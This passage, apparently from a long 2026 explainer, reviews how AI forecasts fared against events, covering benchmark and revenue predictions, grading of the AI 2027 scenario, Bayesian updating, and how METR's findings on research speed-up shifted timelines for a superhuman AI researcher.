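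Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

The organizers hoped to learn whose views of the distant future deserve more trust, so they compared each person's accuracy so far with that person's estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, meaning that people who feared a catastrophe had been about as accurate on short-run questions as those who didn't. This isn't a strong test of beliefs about AI, though, because many of the settled questions were about other subjects, such as carbon capture, nuclear weapons and the price of hydrogen, and skill at forecasting those may have little to do with judgement about superintelligence.

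### Eighteen months of underestimates

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many critics accused him of believing the industry's hype. He later joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, where he had to make numerical forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares his forecasts and other people's with what had happened by October 2026.

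| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
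| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests. The gap on FrontierMath was 62 percentage points. Scores often rise very quickly in the middle of a test's range, so a modest error in timing can produce a very large error in points, but Todd's timing error was also large. He hadn't expected a score as high as 97% until 2030, and AI came close to that more than three years early.

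He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also underestimated small gains on low scores. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, though it barely shows on an ordinary chart.

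The LEAP panel seems to have made the first of these mistakes as late as spring 2026. When a survey opened on 20 April, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

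The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, but at 50% success it had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. If the 80% horizon had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached nearly 6 hours by December, as Todd predicted. The panel could therefore have made a more accurate forecast by extending the trend. Its longer-term forecast also implies slower growth than the trend, since the median expert didn't expect a horizon of 8 hours until 2030, and the trend would get there in early 2027.

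A median forecast can hide the people who expected this progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the panel's superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, far above the panel's median.

### Forecasters who got the benchmarks right

People who already expected fast progress had much less trouble forecasting it. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 volunteers, most of whom were fairly new to AI and had unusually short timelines.

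| Measure | Figure given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
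| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The volunteers' forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. On FrontierMath, they predicted a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd, writing several months later, predicted for the end of 2026.

The forecasters had some luck with the timing. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that this score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Without the answers given afterward, the survey would have been another case of forecasters badly underestimating AI in mathematics.

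The volunteers' biggest mistake was on revenue, partly because the $4.7 billion starting point they were given used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the correct starting point, for the end of 2024, was about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

Epoch AI also compared the volunteers who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher scores but was about as accurate as the second. One good year on benchmarks therefore couldn't show which group was right about the longer run. Some people expect high-level machine intelligence later because they think benchmark progress will be slow, while others expect fast progress on benchmarks but don't think it means very much.

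An earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus offered prize money for forecasts of AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too fast nor too slow, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though by too little to rule out chance.

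The overestimates may have little bearing on AI progress. Some of the computing questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given half-year depends on conference deadlines. The forecasts were also poor in general, only slightly more accurate than a guess that treated every value in the range as equally likely. Still, forecasters were already underestimating benchmark scores before most of the surprises of the ChatGPT era, which fits the later pattern.

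### Mathematics

No forecasts have aged worse than those about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous questions, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. People gave very different answers about AI's chances with the others, partly because the questions differed:

- In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a major open problem of this kind. Todd reports a median of about 2054.
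- In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. They gave this a 20% chance by 2030, according to Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, and a 60% chance by 2040.
- In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, whenever that happened. The question came from isinlor (2020), in *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*.
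- In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) still had a median of December 2035. This question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, and only 17 people had answered it.

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the company wrote out its full results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

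On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, likely more than people had ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

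The researchers' median forecast was 30 years, and the breakthrough came after 21 months. We can't tell from the median alone what chance they gave to such an early date. Someone with that median who thought the breakthrough was equally likely in any month, if it hadn't happened already, would have given it about a 4% chance of happening within 21 months.

The LEAP experts did a little better, since a 20% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens, and theirs covered more than five years. But spreading their 20% in the same way gives only about a 4% chance for the first year, and Navier–Stokes was solved within about a year of the survey. Todd had given AI a 7% chance by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had expected coming up with new ideas to be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one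 of the few who predicted the breakthrough. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Wording still matters for the last of the Metaculus questions because the Riemann proof was a collaboration. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That easily counts as substantial assistance, but not as an AI working independently. Journals can also take years to review a proof, so a forecaster who said 2035 could still lose few points for missing one of the largest surprises in the history of AI.

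Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether the Riemann proof marked the beginning of superintelligence. But an error of decades in forecasts about mathematics, where a computer can check the work, doesn't mean that forecasts about surgery or management are off by as much.

### A scenario that was too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming at a leading company and then becoming superintelligent, all within 2027. The scenario includes many specific predictions that the project can check against events as they happen.

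AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress through the end of 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. AI 2027 had forecast a takeoff during 2027, 21 to 33 months after its publication. At the slower pace, that becomes about 32 to 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI Futures Project estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

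The single percentage covers a wide range of results:

- **Programming:** The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, not the predicted 85%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Company value:** OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario had a company reach it.
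- **Competition:** The leading American company was at most about two months ahead of its rivals, not three to nine.

The result also depends on the forecasters' choices. Seven of their 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the speed predicted in one version of their forecast and 66% of the speed predicted in another. The two versions differ because the graph they originally published contained an error.

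In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of what it had forecast. At 75%, the figure it used for its calculations, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI from about mid-2027. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the project dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, on which AI had fallen behind. Its least accurate prediction was about how prominent AI would become in a survey of public concerns. It had also expected China to have merged its AI projects by then, which apparently hadn't happened.

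In August, AI was also speeding up research much less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because its authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. This prediction matters most for an intelligence explosion, and the actual speed-up may since have caught up with it. The scenario predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If AI caused most of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in November, software progress there is already at least twice as fast as it would be without AI.

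Todd and the AI Futures Project drew opposite conclusions from AI progress in 2025 because their expectations differed. Todd had expected less progress, so he had reason to bring his dates forward. The AI Futures Project had expected more, and its timelines got longer over the year. The claim that "AI keeps beating forecasts" therefore gives people no reason to change their minds if AI hasn't beaten their own forecasts.

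### Promises and famous failures

Company leaders and well-known scientists have made some of the worst forecasts in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its eleven predictions by September 2026. One was right, the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Four were wrong:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
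- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

One success in five is a bad record, but the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be extreme. It also scores a forecast that was a few months early the same as one that was decades early. AI's share of the code at Anthropic passed 80% in May 2026, so Amodei's number was wrong for 2025 but may soon be right, at least at his own company. Todd thinks company leaders were generally only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

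Older forecasts missed by far more. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists several by founders of the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which they still can't. In 1970 Marvin Minsky said that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In 1988 Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power, much as Kurzweil later did, and expected humanlike abilities by about 2010.

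The archive includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. But it does show that recent errors are smaller. Simon predicted twenty years and more than sixty have passed, whereas the leaders Todd describes were late by a year or less. Their forecasts were also about much nearer events, which are easier to predict. A chief executive who reliably predicts the next model may be no better than Simon was at long-range forecasts, such as those for 2040.

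Hinton's forecast failed for a different reason. It required him to be right about medicine as a profession as well as about AI. Even if AI reads scans well, hospitals may still need as many radiologists. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Bolt also argues that AI makes workers more productive without eliminating their jobs.

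### Growth and jobs

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by 2026. They underestimated AI revenue, but a hundred billion dollars a year, though extraordinary for two young companies, is only about a third of 1% of American output.

Being right about growth and jobs also took less skill than being right about mathematics. A forecaster could do it by assuming that the economy would carry on much as before, which is one of the simple rules that individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This assumption works until something dramatic happens, so being right about growth and jobs doesn't show whether a forecaster would foresee an explosion. People who expect one in the 2030s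 also predicted an ordinary economy in 2026.

The benchmark errors are more informative, but mainly about timing. Someone who saw AI reach a level in 2026 that they hadn't expected until 2030 has reason to think AI will match human researchers sooner too, but much less reason to change their view of what happens after that.

Forecasts about a transformed economy are harder to judge, both because of the long wait and because forecasters' answers can be inconsistent. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. Hadshar reports that when the organizers asked again afterwards, the median was 3% by 2100 but 3.8% by 2070, even though any such growth by 2070 would also count towards the 2100 forecast. At least some of the forecasters must have contradicted themselves, which suggests that they had no firm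 view of such an unlikely event.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five experts answered.

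## How do forecasters revise their view of a fast takeoff?

AI's results in mathematics gave most forecasters good reason to predict earlier dates. But those results are evidence for a fast takeoff only if they were more likely in a world where one is coming than in a world where one isn't.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow once AI did all AI research. They then hear that a new model has a striking benchmark score, and that independent evaluators have found AI making one company's research much faster. The probabilities in this table are illustrative:

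| News | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking benchmark score | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 12% |
| Measured research speed-up | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

Models would probably have improved on the benchmark whether or not a fast takeoff was coming, so the score is weak evidence for one. The speed-up in research from AI is much stronger evidence, because AI can't set off an intelligence explosion without first contributing a great deal to research.

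### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can multiply likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose someone with a 10% belief reads METR's November 2026 findings about Anthropic, then a blog post explaining them, then a forecast based on them. If they treat each as a sixfold update, their odds go from 1:9 to 216:9, and their belief rises to 96%. But all three sources rely on the same measurement, so they should update only once, to 40%.

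This mistake is easy to make because forecasters read one another's drafts. When Cotra wrote that compounding acceleration would naively lead to superintelligence within a year, she thanked Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, for their comments. Four days later, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their own forecast, which relied heavily on the same METR estimate. Their agreement with Cotra is weaker evidence than it would be if they had all worked separately from different data.

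Two pieces of evidence can also partly overlap. METR measured Anthropic's speed-up on an index made from benchmark scores, so someone who has already accounted for the speed-up has little more to learn from the individual scores. The likelihood ratio for the second piece should be based on how surprising it is to someone who already knows the first.

### Why forecasts shouldn't drift

In the example above, the forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that evaluators will find a speed-up. If they do, the forecaster's belief rises to 40%. If they look and find nothing, it falls to 4.7%. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is where the forecaster started:

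0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 4.7% = 10%

A forecaster shouldn't expect evidence they haven't seen yet to raise their estimate on average. If they do, they should raise it now.

People should also change their minds when evidence they expected doesn't appear. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen fairly good arguments for very rapid progress that year, perhaps enough to bring METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump, which was evidence against the faster possibility he had been considering.

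A forecaster whose estimates keep moving in the same direction is probably revising them too little each time. Todd found that most forecasters' errors since early 2025 had been underestimates of how fast AI would progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspects that many of the people who shortened their timelines after METR's report were "fixing their failure to update previously". He asks what people had expected METR to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace.

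A run of revisions in one direction can be chance. If upward and downward revisions are equally likely, five in a row will go the same way one time in 16. A hundred forecasters revising after the same news also don't amount to a hundred independent tests.

Median dates can mislead too. Someone who gives human-level AI a 7% chance of arriving each year will always have a median almost ten years away. The median therefore moves back a year for every year that passes without it, even though they haven't made a mistake or changed their mind about the yearly chance. The probability they give to its arrival by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, is a better check for drift.

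### Extending a trend

The simplest way to update a forecast date with new data is to take a measure that has grown steadily and extend its trend to the value that would correspond to the milestone. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) applied this method to the revenue of frontier AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gave the method only some weight because earlier fast-growing technology sectors all eventually levelled off, and it's unclear what revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

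The choice of milestone can matter more than errors in the data. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in METR's human times could make its time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that would move a forecast by only about four months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding completely from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that brought his date forward by about six months.

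A mistake in the growth rate is worse because it compounds. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and got a median date of 2050 for human-level AI. Davidson later extended the method. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on AI Futures Project's grading of its scenario, the blogger Scott Alexander found that both had been close on spending and the price of computing. But they had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was 200%. Cotra had taken her estimate of algorithmic improvement mainly from one paper. Over five years, 30% a year makes software 3.7 times as efficient, while 200% a year makes it 243 times as efficient.

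A steady trend may also track the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, horizons on real work would lag those on METR's tasks by about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. Four months is a short period, but if he is right, the chart will become less useful for predicting when AI can take over research.

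### Filtering a growth model

Trend lines leave out the effect of AI on its own development. The AI Futures Project therefore uses a model that includes it, with three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, at which point a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its coding AI.
2. AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. That produces a Superhuman AI Researcher.
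3. AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches the limits of intelligence or progress fizzles out.

A fast takeoff in this model usually requires research taste to improve quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Better coding helps less and less because chips for experiments become the bottleneck. In some runs, superintelligence arrives months after the Superhuman AI Researcher, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress depends on more computing power.

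To make a forecast, the project gives each uncertain number a range and runs the model many times, with different values in each run. When new data come in, it can discard every run that contradicts them and use the dates from the rest. This is a form of Bayes' rule. If early dates are more common among the remaining runs than among the full set, the forecast moves earlier.

According to the project, only some of the numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Filtering can improve the guesses, but it can't correct a mistake that every run shares. It is also unreliable when hardly any runs remain, because the new forecast depends on combinations of values that the forecasters had considered very unlikely.

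### Grading an earlier scenario

A forecaster who has published a detailed scenario can compare the pace of events with it, then lengthen or shorten the rest of the timeline to match. Using this method, AI Futures Project found that events were moving at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted and projected a takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Combining many measures into one percentage can hide the most important one. The blog Second Thoughts objected that AI's estimated boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than test scores are, but it can grow quickly without AI doing any AI research.

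A detailed scenario will inevitably get some details wrong. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario followed what its authors thought most likely on the big questions, but that they had to fill in many details they knew were improbable. He thought they had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. Getting such a detail wrong should hardly count against the scenario, but its authors could excuse almost any miss this way unless they say in advance which predictions matter.

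Stretching all the dates by the same amount also assumes that politics and society change at the same pace as technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, and found that its technical predictions mostly held up but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't.

### Asking what would change people's minds

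All these methods start after the evidence has arrived. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked eight experts and ten superforecasters beforehand how various discoveries would affect their forecasts.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and software efficiency. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

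| Chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no extra information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Most of the disagreement disappears in the second row. The hypothetical result had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters but barely changed the experts' forecast, perhaps because the experts already expected AI to get that far. A single person who gave the superforecasters' two answers could have thought such AI at most 44% likely (8 ÷ 18). So the groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI could soon do long research projects, and much less about what would follow.

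Both the experts and the superforecasters in the study thought they would learn little if AI outperformed people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected this to happen by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

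The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the effects on society. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Asking them to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.

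Conditional questions like these can show which evidence is worth collecting, but their wording has to be clear. METR found signs that some participants had understood the acceleration question differently. The medians are also fragile because there were so few participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude. When the evidence arrives, people may not revise their views as they predicted. The question is still open, since a two-year period that ends before 2029 can begin as late as January 2027.

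### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more publicly than almost anyone else. It has changed its milestones as well as its dates, so not all the rows below are directly comparable.

| Published | Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo: 2028, previously 2027 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Model: 2032, previously 2027–2028 |
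| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028, previously late 2029. Lifland: mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters: 2027. Kokotajlo previously: end of 2028 |

Kokotajlo first delayed his forecast before the scenario was published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the summer of 2024, but that the team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely single year. The other team members had later medians, and the post describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

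A forecaster's most likely year can differ from their median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 20% and 2029 10%, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* that November explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

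In December 2025 a new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. The project attributed the delay more to better modelling than to events in AI. In particular, it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. A change like this is legitimate, but it shows that a forecast can move by several years mainly because the model was revised.

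Lifland then set his own median later still, at mid-2032 rather than the model's late 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April, choosing 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, and thought it had served him well. Judging by his latest forecast, the second adjustment went in the wrong direction. Although his timeline was longer than the model's, he thought a fast takeoff slightly more likely, raising the chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder from 26% to 30%.

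Newspapers made the delay look bigger than it was by comparing two different measures. As *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the project's old most likely year with its new median.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their dates back towards the present. New models had continued the faster trend in time horizons, and METR had revised its method in a way that made the trend steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also noted that coding agents had become much more useful and popular. They gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner, because they would have counted silence from such researchers as evidence against it.

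In August the project began to rely mainly on coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI had already doubled their speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once the speed-up reached twentyfold. The gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Forecasts based on time horizons and revenue gave him almost the same date, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed important inputs to all three forecasts, so they weren't fully independent. Less than three months later, he abandoned them for an earlier date.

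### Several routes to 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The METR report was their biggest single reason.

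They inferred from it that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
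| Extend staff's reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation reported by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the growth-model runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The research taste method assumes that progress will continue at its recent, faster pace without accelerating further. The earlier date ignores uncertainty in the model's numbers, and the later one includes it. The labour uplift method assumes that the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff will keep growing exponentially. That projection could be too slow, because it leaves out further automation, or too fast, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. For the automation method, the forecasters extended Anthropic's chart of how much of its research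 AI does at each level of independence.

The fourth method is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point on the index has recently multiplied AI's contribution to research by a larger factor than the point before, and the forecasters assume this factor will keep rising linearly. They get December 2027 if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened in a shorter time. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that a software-only singularity happens, so its date can't be evidence that one will.

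The filtered growth model gives the earliest date because AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026 in most of the surviving runs, and because the model includes the extra progress that further automation brings. If the runs must also show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moves later, because the acceleration must then have grown more slowly than in most runs that match November alone.

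These methods share much of their evidence. The filtered model and the research taste method both depend on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, and the uplift and automation figures come from Anthropic or its staff. If Anthropic's pace that year was unusual, or if AI contributed less to it than METR thinks, several of the dates will be wrong together.

The 1.7 is uncertain, though the February date takes it as given. It is 2^0.8, based on METR's guesses that the overall speed-up is twofold and that AI caused 80% of it. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, which would give 1.2 to 2.4 by the same calculation. If the overall speed-up is 2 but AI caused only half of it, the result is 1.4. Since 1.7 was very improbable under the August model, a forecaster who trusted that model at all should suspect that the true figure is lower.

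The surprise should also reduce trust in the model. If a forecaster had trusted it nine times as much as a rival, and it gave this result a 4% chance while the rival gave it 40%, they should now trust the two about equally. Filtering doesn't make this adjustment, because it discards runs but keeps the model. Lifland and colleagues did look for what had gone wrong, including faults in the model's structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

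### How far should METR's findings move people?

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) reports largely endorsing METR's findings at first but growing less comfortable with them after a couple of weeks. One objection is that the findings concern only AI research, so they give no reason for someone who thinks AI will struggle to learn other kinds of work, for lack of data, to change their mind. This objection affects the forecast for white-collar work much more than the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

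Tadepalli also finds the reported labour uplift implausible. Cotra had used the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration, and Tadepalli had made a similar case with a sevenfold figure. But in Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold uplift means that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than lose its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

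OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, about how much they would give up to use the latest AI rather than GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. In the same model, the computing answer implies a labour uplift of (1 ÷ 0.7)^(0.45 ÷ 0.55), or about 1.3, and overall progress only 10–12% faster. The full uplift must be larger, because the question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. But GPT-5.2 alone would have to make researchers more than five times as fast for the full uplift to reach seven.

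After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short notes begun that year. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody attributed the 2024 change to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough.

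This shows that a company's pace can double without much help from AI, though AI may still have played a part at Anthropic. That should raise the probability of seeing a speed-up even if no explosion is coming. In the example at the start of this section, raising that probability from 10% to 30% cuts the likelihood ratio from 6 to 2, so the belief rises from 10% to only 18%.

Davidson has updated strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be, partly because some better algorithms may work only with more computing power, which a software explosion couldn't supply. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but he thinks dismissing the possibility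 is clearly a mistake.

The remaining gap between forecasters can be smaller than it sounds. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in late November Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. One piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise Erdil's estimate to 50%.

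### Gaps in the methods

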